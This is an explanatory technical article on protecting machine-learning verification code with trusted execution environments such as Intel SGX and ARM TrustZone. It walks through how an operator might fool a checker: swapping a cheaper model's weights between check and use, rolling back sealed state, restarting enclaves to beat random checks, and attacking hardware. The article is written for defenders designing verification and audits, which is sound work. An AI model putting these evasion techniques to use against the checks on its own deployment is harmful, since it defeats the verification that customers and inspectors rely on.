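# Trusted execution environments for protecting machine-learning verification code on untrusted hardware

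## Why verification code needs protected hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a computer processor that runs a program out of reach of the rest of the machine, its operating system, and its administrators. Two of the best-known designs are Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) and ARM's TrustZone. Most phones contain a TEE, which guards the owner's fingerprint or face data. Cloud companies offer servers with TEEs so that customers can process sensitive data without exposing it to the company's staff. Researchers have also used TEEs to run a small program that checks the work of a large AI model on a computer whose owner may have reason to cheat.

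### An operator with a reason to cheat

Suppose a company sells access to a language model with 70 billion parameters, the learned numbers (also called weights) that determine what the model does. The company runs the model on its own server, where graphics processors (GPUs) do most of the arithmetic. A customer pays for the 70-billion-parameter model and wants proof that each answer came from it, and not from a related model with 8 billion parameters that costs much less to run. An inspector might want the same proof. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers such inspections, in which one side declares what its AI computers are doing and the other needs a way to check the declaration. In both cases the company is the operator, meaning whoever controls the machine, its operating system and often the building it stands in.

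*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes the commercial version of the problem, in which the operator can swap in a smaller model, or a quantised copy of the right one (the same weights stored with fewer bits), for some or all requests. There is some evidence that sellers do this. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 endpoints run by three unofficial resellers of well-known models. Eleven (45.83%) failed a fingerprint test, which compares replies to crafted prompts with those of known models. On a medical benchmark, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. A fingerprint match is statistical and doesn't prove which model ran behind the endpoint, and unofficial resellers are a poor guide to how the large providers behave.

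The easiest response is to test the service from outside, but this works badly. When Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell a model's text from that of its quantised copy, accuracy was around 50%, the level expected by chance. A statistical comparison of whole sets of answers did better, but when the substitute model wrote only a fifth of the answers, the comparison flagged the provider about as often as it would have flagged an honest one. An operator can also recognise popular benchmark questions and route them to the real model. Customers can't reliably check answers by rerunning prompts on a local copy either. Even with random sampling switched off, the outputs of commercial services for two smaller models never exactly matched those of a local copy across 100 prompts. Work on such audits continues, but *API-TAIL* (2026) still treats occasional substitution as the hard case, and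 the one that makes economic sense for a dishonest provider.

If the customer puts a checker on the server, where it can read the weights and the intermediate numbers, the operator can fake its verdict. Suppose the checker follows the computation and signs a verdict of "pass" with a secret key. The operator can edit the checker so that it always signs "pass", give it the 70-billion-parameter weights on disk while the GPU runs the small model, or copy the key out of memory and sign verdicts without running the checker.

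An operator needs little ingenuity to tamper with verification code on its own machines. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) describes a malicious administrator as someone who can modify programs before they start and read or write their memory while they run. Any software protection runs on top of layers that the operator controls. Having the company sign its own answers doesn't help either because, as *FlashProve-Next* (2026) points out, the signature comes from the party under suspicion.

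A TEE protects against someone editing the verification program or stealing its key. It does not, by itself, protect against false claims about which weights the GPU is using, so the checker must be designed to handle those.

### Three jobs for a checker

"Verifying" a model can mean quite different things, and a checker that does one job well may be useless for another.

One job of verification code is to check the arithmetic. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) describes a system in which an untrusted GPU does the heavy calculation and code in a TEE verifies the results. On its own, this check catches a GPU that returns wrong numbers, but it would not catch an operator who substitutes the 8-billion-parameter model and runs it correctly.

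Another job is to check which model and which code ran. The direct way is to put the whole inference server inside a TEE that extends to the GPU, and have the hardware sign a statement of what it loaded. Cai and colleagues tried this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on NVIDIA's H100 GPU. Throughput fell by 15.38% with a single request and by 2.88% with 64 requests at once, which is closer to how a busy service runs. The indirect way requires the checker to already hold a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint) of the promised weights. If it checks the GPU's arithmetic against only those weights, correct arithmetic is evidence that the right model ran.

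The remaining job is to judge whether an output or action is acceptable. The right model, computed correctly, can still leak a patient's name or try to delete a database. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists output filters and policy gates on AI agents' actions among the tools already in commercial use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* similarly separates an inspector's goal of establishing that models and data are as declared from the goal of establishing that they have required properties, such as a particular result on a safety evaluation. Protected hardware can show that a filter ran unmodified, but it cannot make the filter effective, and the filter is of little use if the operator can send answers around it.

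Ansari examined the documentation of the largest providers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock) in May 2026 and found that none offered TEE-attested inference through its programming interface. Ansari attributes this to product decisions rather than missing technology, which seems right, because several smaller companies already sell attested inference. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026) lists NEAR AI Cloud, Tinfoil and Venice among them.

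### What the hardware promises

An enclave, a term that comes from SGX, is one protected program and its memory inside a TEE. The host is all the other hardware and software on the machine, including the GPU in the example. The relying party is the customer or inspector, who examines a signed statement from the hardware (a remote attestation) and decides whether to accept the result. Many papers call the checker the "verifier", but attestation standards use that word for the party who examines the attestation.

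The trusted computing base (TCB) is everything that must work correctly for the security claim to hold. ANSSI divides it into the processor and its firmware, which the manufacturer supplies, and the code that runs inside the enclave, which the user supplies.

Security engineers usually sort protections into confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means outsiders cannot read the data. Integrity means nobody has tampered with the data or the computation; Allen and colleagues write this as Output = Program(Input). Availability means the service keeps running.

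A checker mainly needs integrity. Confidentiality matters mostly because it supports integrity. An operator who can read the signing key can forge verdicts, and some checks depend on random numbers that the operator must not see in advance. Protected hardware cannot guarantee availability, because the operator can always turn it off. The relying party therefore has to treat a missing attestation as a failed check. Otherwise the operator could cheat by switching the checker off whenever the small model is answering.

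The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), an industry document, defines a TEE by three properties: confidentiality of data, integrity of data and integrity of code. It treats attestation as an optional extra, though a distant customer can hardly do without it. Applied to the example, the promises and the gaps look like this:

| Property | Does a TEE aim to provide it? | Meaning for the checker |
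|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Yes | The host's software cannot read or change the checker's memory |
| Code integrity | Yes | The operator cannot alter the running checker |
| Attestable identity | Yes, in designs with remote attestation | The customer can learn which code the TEE loaded |
| Bug-free code | No | A flawed checker runs faithfully, flaws included |
| Truthful inputs | No | The host can still hand over the wrong weights |
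| Continued service | No | The operator can stop the checker at any time |
| Freedom from every leak | No | Timing, memory access or power use may reveal secrets |
| Resistance to every physical attack | No | Someone with access to the board may get through |

An enclave cannot establish that its inputs are true. Allen and colleagues use the example of a weather report. A trusted program can establish that the report came from a particular website, but not that it is raining. Similarly, an enclave can correctly attest that it received some numbers and found them consistent, even if those numbers had nothing to do with the answer the customer got.

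Physical attacks pose a different problem because the operator in the example owns the server. The Confidential Computing Consortium said a TEE should address simpler physical attacks, such as monitoring the memory bus, and excluded only long or invasive ones. Three years later, ANSSI found that hardware vendors explicitly exclude physical attacks from their security targets. This is partly because the hardware changed. According to Allen and colleagues, newer server designs gave up the stronger memory protection of the original SGX to cover terabytes of memory at low cost.

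ANSSI advises users not to rely on trusted execution environments (TEEs) if the provider may be hostile. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) similarly describes TEE-backed checks on AI workloads as fairly quick to deploy but probably not secure against sophisticated actors with unrestricted physical access.

A TEE makes cheating harder but does not rule it out. Instead of just editing a file, the operator has to attack the hardware or find a flaw in it. That may well be enough to stop a company trying to cut its GPU bill, but probably not a government hiding a prohibited project. Ansari rated twenty mechanisms, including TEEs, and found none adequate against an operator with a state's resources.

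### Where the idea came from, and its main rival

The proposal to use secure hardware this way predates the current market for language models. In April 2020, in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues looked for ways AI developers could support their public claims with evidence. Among other things, they hoped for assurance that a cloud provider had not saved on computing by secretly running a weaker model than the one it advertised. The customer described above has almost the same worry.

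The obstacle at the time was that commodity processors had TEEs, but the specialised AI chips increasingly used for the largest models did not. The report recommended that industry and academia develop security features for those chips or work out good practice for using existing secure hardware. NVIDIA took the first approach with its confidential mode for the H100, which became generally available in June 2024, as Allen and colleagues recount. Other researchers took the second, leaving the GPU untrusted and checking its work from an ordinary processor's TEE.

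Zero-knowledge proofs of inference can verify a computation without trusted hardware. The operator supplies a mathematical certificate that the computation was correct, without revealing the weights, so the customer needn't trust any chip maker. However, Allen and colleagues put the overhead of such proofs several orders of magnitude above that of TEEs.

*FlashProve-Next* observes that existing full proofs cover an integer or fixed-point version of the model, while production systems use floating-point numbers. The two versions can produce different results on long texts, leaving an honest operator without a valid proof of its output. But the paper also rejects TEEs, arguing that attestation only moves the customer's trust to the chip vendor's keys, firmware and resistance to leaks. The need for protected hardware is therefore only practical, and depends on the current overhead of proofs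 and a willingness to trust the chip maker more than the operator.

### Why the checker should be small

The main argument for a small, separate checker is that the relying party has to trust less than it would with a GPU that has its own TEE, even if that GPU can run the entire model with only a few percent loss of speed.

*Double Blind Evals* (2026) lists the software in a typical large enclave: firmware, a guest operating system kernel, a startup system, a container runtime and the application. A vulnerability in any of these layers can, in principle, undo the protection. Attestation gives the customer a hash of what the TEE loaded, but the hash is informative only if somebody has read the code behind it and found it sound. An auditor can read a few thousand lines, but nobody will read an operating system kernel for a single inspection.

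In 2025, ANSSI found that the situation was even worse on rented cloud machines. No provider let customers audit the full chain of software that starts a protected virtual machine, and some of the earliest code to run came from the provider, who is also the operator. ANSSI judged the situation better for small SGX-style enclaves, where some offerings gave the customer control over all the code.

A small program also has fewer points of contact with the host. The host is a potential attacker, so the code in the enclave must treat every message from it as hostile, and mistakes are less likely when the only messages are blocks of numbers to check. A checker on an ordinary processor can also, in principle, examine results from any accelerator, whereas GPU attestation ties the customer to particular chips and, as *FlashProve-Next* notes, does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium.

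Using an enclave takes engineering effort and slows the program down. Developers must split their program into a trusted and an untrusted part. This is hard enough that many use frameworks that load the entire application into the enclave, which loses the advantage of a small TCB. The split is especially awkward for language models. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* describes how a straightforward division makes the system alternate between GPU computation, data transfer and work inside the TEE at every step. Some operations left to the TEE, such as the softmax function that turns attention scores into proportions, are no longer lightweight at the sizes these models use.

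Making the checker smaller shrinks only the user's part of the TCB. Even a ten-line checker would depend on the processor, its firmware and the manufacturer's signing keys, which outsiders can inspect only in part. Allen and colleagues note that the design of attestation would not stop a manufacturer that colluded with a spy agency from issuing valid attestations for a fake enclave.

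## How Intel SGX isolates an enclave

Intel SGX isolates an enclave using a set of processor instructions and memory checks. In the running example, these protect the checker. The rest of the application, which loads the checker and passes data to it, is part of the host. *Intel SGX Explained*, by Costan and Devadas, describes a design for machines where all the privileged software may be malicious, including the kernel (the core of the operating system) and the hypervisor (which runs virtual machines).

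The operating system still allocates memory for an enclave, loads its code and decides when it runs. The processor checks these steps and blocks any that would break the enclave's isolation.

### From loading to exit

An enclave begins as an ordinary file that anyone can read, including the operator, so the checker can't ship with its signing key inside and has to create the key after it starts. Intel (2026) describes the loading steps in its *Software Developer's Manual*. The ECREATE instruction reserves a range of addresses and creates an enclave control record that software cannot access directly. EADD then adds the code and data in 4 KB pages, and EEXTEND feeds their contents into a running hash, 256 bytes at a time. Finally, EINIT locks the hash, which becomes the enclave's measurement, and makes the enclave ready to run.

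None of this stops the operator from loading an altered checker. If the operator changed one instruction so that the checker always reported a pass, SGX would load and protect that version equally well. The measurement would be different, but the customer would have to notice the difference.

The measurement also covers only what the builder chose to measure. If the builder adds a page without running EEXTEND on it, the page could contain anything without changing the hash, so the builder should run EEXTEND on every page of the checker's code. Newer processors let a running enclave add memory after EINIT has locked the hash. That memory is fine for scratch space but not for code that the customer wants to identify.

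The host starts the checker with EENTER, which can only jump to entry points that the builder fixed in advance. Otherwise the operator could skip the checking code and jump straight to the instructions that sign a verdict.

Servers often interrupt running programs, for instance when a network packet arrives. The operating system can then read whatever an ordinary program had in the processor's registers. With an enclave, the processor saves the registers in enclave memory and clears them before handing over control. ERESUME later restores the saved state, and the enclave carries on. *CCX* (Schulze, Holz and Freiling, 2026), which presents a system for running SGX programs on ARM processors, also describes a newer extension called AEX-Notify, which runs a handler inside the enclave after each interruption. The handler can take countermeasures if the operating system is using interrupts to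 spy on the enclave.

When the checker finishes, it exits the enclave with EEXIT. This instruction does not clear the registers, so the checker's code has to erase any secrets from them before exiting. The operating system can later reclaim the enclave's pages with EREMOVE.

SGX also has a debug mode, in which the host can read and write the enclave's memory. An operator could load the genuine checker in this mode and still get the correct measurement. The customer therefore has to read a separate debug flag in the attestation and reject any enclave that has it on.

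### How the processor tracks enclave memory

Enclave pages sit in a reserved region of memory called the Enclave Page Cache (EPC). On current servers this is a protected part of the ordinary memory chips, despite the name. The processor keeps a separate table, the Enclave Page Cache Map, with one entry for every page. According to Intel's manual, each entry records:

- whether the page is valid and accessible
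- which enclave it belongs to
- what type of page it is
- the address at which the enclave may use it
- whether the enclave may read, write or execute it

When a program tries to use an enclave page, the processor translates the address as usual, using page tables that the operating system controls. It then compares the result with the map. If the program is outside the enclave that owns the page, the access fails.

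The address in each map entry prevents the operating system from rearranging the enclave's pages, because each page is valid only at its original address. Suppose the checker keeps the hash of the 70-billion-parameter model on one page and a hash supplied by the host on another. Without the address check, a malicious operating system could swap the two pages by editing the page tables, without reading or writing either page, and the checker would then compare the wrong data.

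Intel engineers Johnson, Makaram and colleagues (2021) write in *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* that SGX encrypts code and data only when they leave the processor package. Enclave data in the caches inside the package is unencrypted, and only the access checks keep other software from reading or changing it. All enclaves on a machine share one memory encryption key, so the same checks also separate enclaves from each other.

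If the EPC fills up, the operating system can move enclave pages to ordinary memory or disk. The processor encrypts each page on its way out and stores a version number for it in protected memory. When the page returns, its version has to match, so the host can't hand back an older copy. Schulze and colleagues note that this swapping can be a major bottleneck.

### What crosses the boundary

An SGX enclave can't open a file, use the network or operate a GPU by itself, so it has to call code outside the enclave. This kind of call is known as an OCALL, and a call from the host into the enclave is an ECALL. Intel's development kit generates much of the code for both from a description that the developer writes.

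Intel warns in its SGX developer guide that the host chooses which of the enclave's thread contexts an incoming call will use. Calls may also carry unexpected arguments or return unexpected values, and a function outside the enclave may not perform the requested operation.

Suppose the checker calls out to have the GPU multiply two matrices. The host replies with a pointer to the result, a length and a status code, and each of them can be an attack:

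- **The pointer.** Enclave code can use ordinary memory as well as its own, so a pointer from the host may lead back into the enclave. If the checker then copied the "result" into a log file outside, it might copy out its own signing key. It has to confirm that the whole buffer lies outside the enclave.
- **The length.** If the checker has set aside room for 4,096 numbers and the host announces 400,000, a careless copy will overwrite whatever comes next in enclave memory.
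- **The value.** The status code may report success when the GPU did nothing, and the matrix may be wrong. Generated code can check where a buffer lies and how long it is, but the checker has to test the numbers itself.

Checking data once may not be enough if it stays in the host's memory. If a program checks a value and then reads it again to use it, an attacker can change the value between the two reads. This flaw is usually called "time of check to time of use". An enclave is particularly exposed to it because the operating system can pause the enclave between the reads for as long as the change takes.

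The checker can wrongly sign a pass even if no secret leaks and no memory gets corrupted. Suppose it reads the weights from host memory, hashes them and finds that they match the 70-billion-parameter model. The operator then pauses the checker, replaces the weights with those of the 8-billion-parameter model, and lets it continue. If the checker reads the weights from host memory again, it will compare the GPU's arithmetic with the wrong model and sign a pass. To avoid this, the checker should copy each block of weights into the enclave once, then hash and use that copy.

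*KingsGuard* (Allaqband, S and colleagues, 2026) lists published attacks on TEEs by the flaw each exploited. It puts AsyncShock, COIN and the vulnerability CVE-2017-6296 in this class. SmashEx, also listed, exploited the handling of exceptions, which are events, such as errors, that interrupt a program halfway through a step. Most of the software attacks on the list exploited plain memory corruption.

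Their remedy is a modified RISC-V processor that marks sensitive data and tracks it through every operation. The processor blocks marked data from leaving the enclave except along approved paths, with an average performance overhead of 5.69%. SGX has no comparable mechanism. Such tracking also wouldn't help with the swapped weights, because in that case the enclave leaks nothing but returns the wrong verdict.

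### What the operating system still controls

| Resource | What the operator can do | What the checker's designer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | Pause the checker at any point, or run several copies | Never assume that two steps happen close together |
| Paging | Remove pages and watch which ones the checker needs back | Keep secrets out of the pattern of memory accesses |
| Input and output | Drop, delay, alter or repeat messages | Authenticate messages and tie each to one request |
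| Clocks | Supply a false time | Have the customer measure any deadline |
| Shutdown | Stop or restart the checker whenever it suits | Have the customer count a missing verdict as a failure |

Schulze and colleagues state that SGX provides confidentiality and integrity but does not guarantee availability. Besides affecting reliability, this can let an operator defeat a random check by stopping and restarting the program. Suppose the checker tests a random sample of the GPU's work and catches a cheating operator nine times in ten. If the operator can see that a check has failed and kill the enclave before the customer finds out, it can try again. It takes ten attempts on average to get a false result through. The customer therefore has to limit the operator to one attempt per request, or at least learn how many attempts it made.

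### Sealed storage and old state

An enclave's memory does not survive a restart. To keep data longer, the checker has to encrypt it and give it to the host to store, which is called sealed storage. The EGETKEY instruction supplies a key that Intel's manual describes as specific to both the enclave and the platform, so neither a different program nor the same program on another server can obtain it.

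Servers with two processors complicate this, since each processor has its own built-in secrets and an enclave may run on either. Johnson and colleagues explain that the processors jointly generate a set of platform keys. Each stores its own copy, encrypted under its hardware key, so the data remains readable if one processor fails. If someone deletes the platform keys and creates new ones, data sealed under the old keys is lost, though the operator could also destroy that data by deleting the file that contains it.

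A more serious problem is that the key cannot show how old the data is. Suppose the company loses its certification after three failed checks, and the checker keeps the count in a sealed file. The operator saves a copy while the count is zero, then restarts the checker with that copy after the second failure. The old copy decrypts correctly because the same enclave wrote it on the same machine, and the count returns to zero. Security engineers call this a rollback attack. The file is authentic but lacks freshness, meaning that it is not current. The operator could also start two checkers from the same file, so that each counted only some of the failures.

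The usual defence is a trusted counter that can only go up. The checker increases the counter each time it saves its state, and writes the new number into the file. If the number in the file is lower than the counter when the checker restarts, the file is out of date. But none of the enclave instructions in Intel's manual provides a counter that survives a restart, so the counter has to be kept somewhere the operator doesn't control, such as with the customer or on a group of servers with different owners.

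It is probably simplest to give the checker nothing worth rolling back. It can create a new signing key at every start and leave the customer to count the failures. (The version numbers that protect swapped pages don't help here, since they are also lost when the machine restarts.)

### From an integrity tree to AES-XTS

Early SGX could detect someone replaying old memory contents even if that person had physical access to the memory chips. Later server versions can't.

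In the early design, the Memory Encryption Engine stored counters that changed with every write, and codes that tied the encrypted data to the current counters. Further counters protected the first ones, and so on up a tree whose top level stayed inside the processor. If an attacker restored an old block of memory along with its old code and counter, the old values would no longer match the level above. To hide the change, the attacker would have to alter every level, including the one inside the processor.

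The tree made large enclaves inefficient. Johnson and colleagues explain that the processor had to fetch several levels of it from memory, which used bandwidth, and that the tree itself took up space. Each extra level multiplied the amount of memory the tree could protect by eight. An Intel support page, last reviewed in June 2026, lists the maximum EPC before the third generation of Xeon Scalable server processors as 256 MB. Reaching the present maximum of 1 TB would have taken four more levels.

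At two bytes per number, the weights of a language model with 70 billion parameters need about 140 GB, far more than 256 MB. A single weight matrix of 8,192 by 8,192 numbers, a typical size in such models, takes up half of the 256 MB.

Intel dropped the tree for its large servers and adopted AES-XTS, a standard encryption method that needs no counters and adds only a small delay to each memory access. AES-XTS is also deterministic, so the same data at the same address under the same key always produces the same encrypted result. Someone who watches the memory over time can therefore see when a value returns to an earlier one, and can build a dictionary of encrypted values and their likely meanings. In *Intel Architecture Memory Protections for Confidential Computing*, Intel (2026) explains that each 64-byte line of memory consists of four 16-byte blocks, each with its own dictionary.

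The old tree had also detected some software attacks, so Intel had to replace that protection. The main danger was aliasing, in which two addresses lead to the same physical memory and one bypasses the access checks. Johnson and colleagues describe a marker bit, stored in spare space in the error-correcting memory, that records whether an enclave wrote each line. If ordinary software reads an enclave's line, it gets a fixed value instead of the encrypted data. If an enclave reads a line that ordinary software wrote, the system treats this as an attack and disables SGX. The bit can't detect two aliased addresses that are both within enclave memory, so trusted firmware checks for those when the machine starts.

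Some newer processors have an optional mode that also stores a short integrity code with each line of memory. The table below combines ratings from Johnson and colleagues with Intel's 2026 ratings.

| Attack on enclave memory | Early SGX, with tree | Server SGX, standard mode | Server SGX, with integrity codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software reads, alters or replays it | Protected | Protected | Protected |
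| Physical attacker reads it | Protected | Partly | Partly |
| Physical attacker alters it | Protected | Not protected | Partly |
| Physical attacker replays it | Protected | Not protected | Not protected |

The integrity codes don't prevent replay, because an old line and its old code still match. They also take up space otherwise used for error correction, which makes the server less reliable.

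Intel's support page describes EPC memory as "integrity-protected" without qualification, which is misleading for anyone worried about the operator. In a statement about physical attacks on SGX, which a later section covers, Intel (2025) said that AES-XTS gives limited confidentiality and no integrity or replay protection against attackers with physical capabilities. Intel treated the attacks as outside the design's scope and advised relying parties to understand the physical protection of the platforms they trust. This advice does little to help the customer in the example, who already knows that the server is in the operator's own building.

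This change does not suit a small checker. Johnson and colleagues say that Intel made it partly because customers wanted to run whole applications inside enclaves. A checker that works through the weights block by block could run in far less memory and would benefit more from the tree, but neither of the two modes in Intel's 2026 paper restores the tree.

### Which processors offer SGX

SGX appeared in 2015 in Intel's sixth-generation Core processors, which went into ordinary desktops and laptops. Intel dropped it from that line with the eleventh generation. Intel's current list of processors with SGX contains only Xeon models, although Intel warns that some older processors may be missing.

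The amount of enclave memory varies a lot between models, even within a generation:

| Processor family | Maximum EPC per processor |
|---|---|
| Xeon Scalable, 3rd generation | 8, 64 or 512 GB |
| Xeon Scalable, 4th generation | 128 or 512 GB (64 GB on the cheapest models) |
| Xeon Scalable, 5th generation | 64, 128 or 512 GB |
| Xeon 6 | 512 GB |
| Xeon D | 64 GB |
| Xeon E | up to 0.5 GB |

A server with two processors can have up to 1 TB of EPC. Intel launched its newest Xeon family, Xeon 6+, at the Computex trade show in 2026 (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Intel says the family includes SGX, and the specification for one model, the Xeon 6980E+, lists 512 GB of EPC. The optional integrity codes are less widely available. In its 2025 statement, Intel named only the fifth-generation Xeons and the Xeon 6 models with performance cores as supporting them.

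Intel still sells server processors with SGX, so the operator in the example could buy one. But a GPU server built around AMD or ARM processors won't have SGX.

### SGX and TDX

Intel's other TEE, Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), protects an entire virtual machine. Intel has included it in Xeon processors since the fourth generation. The guest operating system and all its applications run inside the protected area, which the hypervisor and the cloud company's administrators cannot access.

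This makes TDX much easier to use. A developer can move an existing program and the operating system it runs on into a protected virtual machine without splitting the program in two.

TDX has a larger trusted computing base than SGX. With SGX, the customer has to trust the processor, its microcode (the low-level instructions built into it), Intel's attestation software and the checker. With TDX, the customer also has to trust the guest's kernel, drivers and system libraries, as well as the TDX Module, Intel software that manages the protected virtual machines. A general-purpose kernel alone has millions of lines of code. Schulze and colleagues report that Intel attributes SGX's continuing popularity in the cloud to its minimal trust boundary, which protected virtual machines lack.

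On these grounds, SGX seems the better choice for a small checker, while TDX suits an operator who wants to protect the entire inference server. Resistance to physical attacks isn't a reason to choose one over the other, since Intel's 2026 ratings for memory protection apply to both and neither detects replayed memory.

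## How ARM TrustZone splits a chip into two worlds

TrustZone divides the whole chip into a Secure World and a Normal World, whereas SGX lets any application set up its own enclave and keeps the enclaves apart. Each processor core runs in one world at a time, and each region of memory and each device belongs to one of them. The ordinary operating system and its apps run in the Normal World. All the protected programs share the Secure World, so a checker there runs alongside programs such as the fingerprint software and the copy protection for films.

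The chip designer Arm uses the name TrustZone for two different mechanisms. TrustZone-A is for phones and servers, and TrustZone-M is for microcontrollers, the small, cheap processors in sensors, locks and appliances.

### Switching worlds on phone and server chips

Arm's *Learn the architecture* (2020) describes TrustZone-A. A control register in each core contains a security-state bit called NS, for "non-secure". Each core also has four privilege levels, with applications running at EL0, operating systems at EL1, hypervisors at EL2 and the most trusted firmware at EL3. Every switch between worlds has to go through EL3, where a program called the secure monitor changes the NS bit.

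Suppose an app in the Normal World wants a checker in the Secure World to examine some data:

1. The app puts its request in memory that both worlds can read and calls a driver in the ordinary operating system.
2. The driver executes the Secure Monitor Call instruction (SMC), which takes the core to EL3.
3. The monitor saves the Normal World's registers, loads the Secure World's and changes the NS bit.
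4. The core drops to EL1, where a trusted operating system passes the request to the checker.

The answer returns by the same route. In SGX, the processor saves and clears the registers when it interrupts an enclave, but in TrustZone software has to do this, which leaves room for error. *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"; Cerdeira, Santos and colleagues, 2020) cites an error in one open-source system's register-saving code that could have let the Normal World run its own code in the Secure World.

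The ordinary operating system usually controls when the Secure World runs, so an operator can keep the checker from running, as with SGX. But Arm notes that a designer can give Secure interrupts priority over other interrupts so that the Normal World can't block them. A protected timer could then run the checker every second regardless of what the operating system does, although the operator could still unplug the device.

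### Filters for memory and devices

TrustZone-A has two physical address spaces, one for each world. Each address effectively has an extra bit that identifies its world, so Secure address 0x8000 and Non-secure address 0x8000 are different locations. Normal World software can use only Non-secure addresses, while Secure World software can use both kinds.

The memory system enforces the division. Each request that crosses the chip's internal wiring carries a Secure or Non-secure label, and filters along the way reject requests with the wrong label. A simple device, such as a timer, belongs entirely to one world. For the main memory, a filter called the TrustZone Address Space Controller divides it into regions, up to nine in one Arm model. Only Secure software can change the controller's settings. *MATEE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a corresponding controller for peripherals.

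This is much coarser than SGX, which tracks the owner of every 4 KB page. It also depends on the chip designer assigning the labels correctly. GPUs and other devices can read memory without going through a processor core, and many don't support TrustZone themselves, so the designer or the startup software has to assign them a fixed label. If a GPU under the operator's control were mistakenly labeled Secure, it could read the checker's memory.

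### The trusted operating system and its applications

The trusted operating system runs at EL1 in the Secure World and hosts trusted applications at EL0. Most phone makers use a proprietary one, such as Qualcomm's QSEE, Trustonic's Kinibi or Samsung's TEEGris. OP-TEE is a widely used open-source alternative. The industry group GlobalPlatform publishes standard interfaces so that a trusted application can run on several of these systems. *TÄMU* (Mao, Shi et al., 2026) found that more than 55% of the trusted applications in its 2025 sample used these interfaces, up from 19% in 2015. However, 94% of those that used them also called functions specific to one system.

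The chip uses a chain of signature checks to control which code is loaded into the Secure World. The first program to run is stored in read-only memory on the chip, where nobody can replace it. It verifies the next program's signature before running it, that program verifies the trusted operating system, and so on. The manufacturer signs the software, and permanent fuses on the chip hold the manufacturer's public key or a hash of it.

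An SGX operator can load an altered checker, and the customer has to notice that the measurement changed. A TrustZone chip with this kind of boot chain should refuse to run the altered checker. However, the customer can't install a checker on that chip unless the device maker agrees to sign it. The boot chain also doesn't protect against an operator who is the device maker, because that operator holds the signing keys.

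An old trusted application with a known flaw is also a risk, because its signature is still valid. Arm describes a counter on the chip that can only go up, which lets the device reject outdated firmware. Manufacturers don't always give trusted applications the same protection. Cerdeira and colleagues report that attackers could make both Qualcomm's and Trustonic's systems load an old, vulnerable version of Widevine, Google's copy-protection software.

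The Secure World also has trouble telling its callers apart. A trusted application may serve several apps and keep data for each, but it receives only their requests, so an app that guesses another's identification number may get the other's data. Liu and colleagues compared OP-TEE, QSEE and Kinibi on eight weaknesses of this general kind and found that all three lacked any defence against four of them. Their own defence signs each identification number with the caller's identity, which increases running time by an average of 2.19%. It relies on the Normal World's operating system to report that identity correctly, so it works against a malicious app on a phone but not against an operator who controls the operating system. A checker facing such an operator should assume that every request comes from the operator.

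### TrustZone on microcontrollers

Arm (2016) designed TrustZone-M from scratch for chips with little memory and power. TrustZone-M has no secure monitor. The location of the running code determines the world, so the processor is in the Secure state when it runs code from Secure memory.

Two attribution units label the memory. The chip designer builds a fixed map into the Implementation Defined Attribution Unit (IDAU). Secure software programs the Security Attribution Unit (SAU), which can override parts of that map. Secure software can also change the SAU's labels while the device runs, so a block of memory can move from one world to the other (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, *VECODI*, 2026).

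Memory is labelled Secure, Non-secure or Non-secure Callable. Code in the Normal World can enter the Secure World only at a Secure Gateway (SG) instruction in Non-secure Callable memory. A jump to any other Secure address causes a fault. The Non-secure Callable label is needed because Secure memory holds data as well as code. A lookup table might happen to contain the same bits as an SG instruction, and without the label an attacker could use those bits to enter the Secure World.

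A developer can create as many entry points as they need, and each call adds only one instruction. If a Normal World interrupt arrives while Secure code is running, the processor saves the registers to the Secure World's stack, then clears the registers before handling the interrupt.

TrustZone-M also provides a defense against the pointer attack used on SGX, in which the host passes the checker an address in protected memory. Its Test Target instruction looks up the region that an address belongs to. If the start and end of a buffer are in the same Non-secure region, the whole buffer is in that region, because regions can't overlap.

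Microcontrollers lack virtual memory, so all their programs use real addresses. A phone's processor translates the addresses each program uses, which lets the trusted operating system give each trusted application its own private view of memory. On a microcontroller, a simpler memory protection unit can block less privileged code from some areas of memory, but Arm makes this unit optional. Kiri and colleagues warn that a flaw in model code running in the Secure World could spread to the key storage or the software updater. Secure memory is also typically limited to tens of kilobytes, too little for a model with 100,000 parameters at one byte each.

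### Control of sensors and actuators

TrustZone lets the checker control a device directly, which an SGX enclave cannot do.

Suppose a factory camera runs a small AI model that stops a press when somebody stands too close, and the factory's manager, who controls the camera's ordinary software, wants to avoid the stoppages. If the model ran in an SGX enclave, its input images and stop commands would pass through the host, so the manager could replay footage of an empty floor or drop the commands. With TrustZone, the device maker can assign both the camera and the press's power switch to the Secure World. The Normal World can't access either, and the press runs only while the model allows it.

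This helps ensure that inputs are truthful, which other TEEs do not do, but the manager could still tape a photograph of an empty floor over the lens.

Giving the Secure World control of a camera also adds code there, because the camera's driver has to run there too. Drivers are complicated and often have bugs. Cerdeira and colleagues found that Qualcomm, Huawei and OP-TEE ran such drivers inside the trusted operating system's kernel, where a bug does the most damage, while Trustonic and Nvidia gave them fewer privileges.

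### One flaw can expose the rest

*ReZone* (2022) explains that the trusted operating system can read and write all memory in both worlds. Anyone who takes it over therefore controls every trusted application, including the verification code.

Cerdeira and colleagues describe a real attack on Qualcomm's TrustZone system. The attacker took control of Widevine, a trusted application, by sending it malformed input. The trusted kernel didn't check the pointers that trusted applications passed to it, so the attacker could then write to any kernel address and take over the kernel too. On an ordinary phone, the attacker first needed another exploit to reach the TrustZone driver, but an operator with full control of the Normal World could skip that step.

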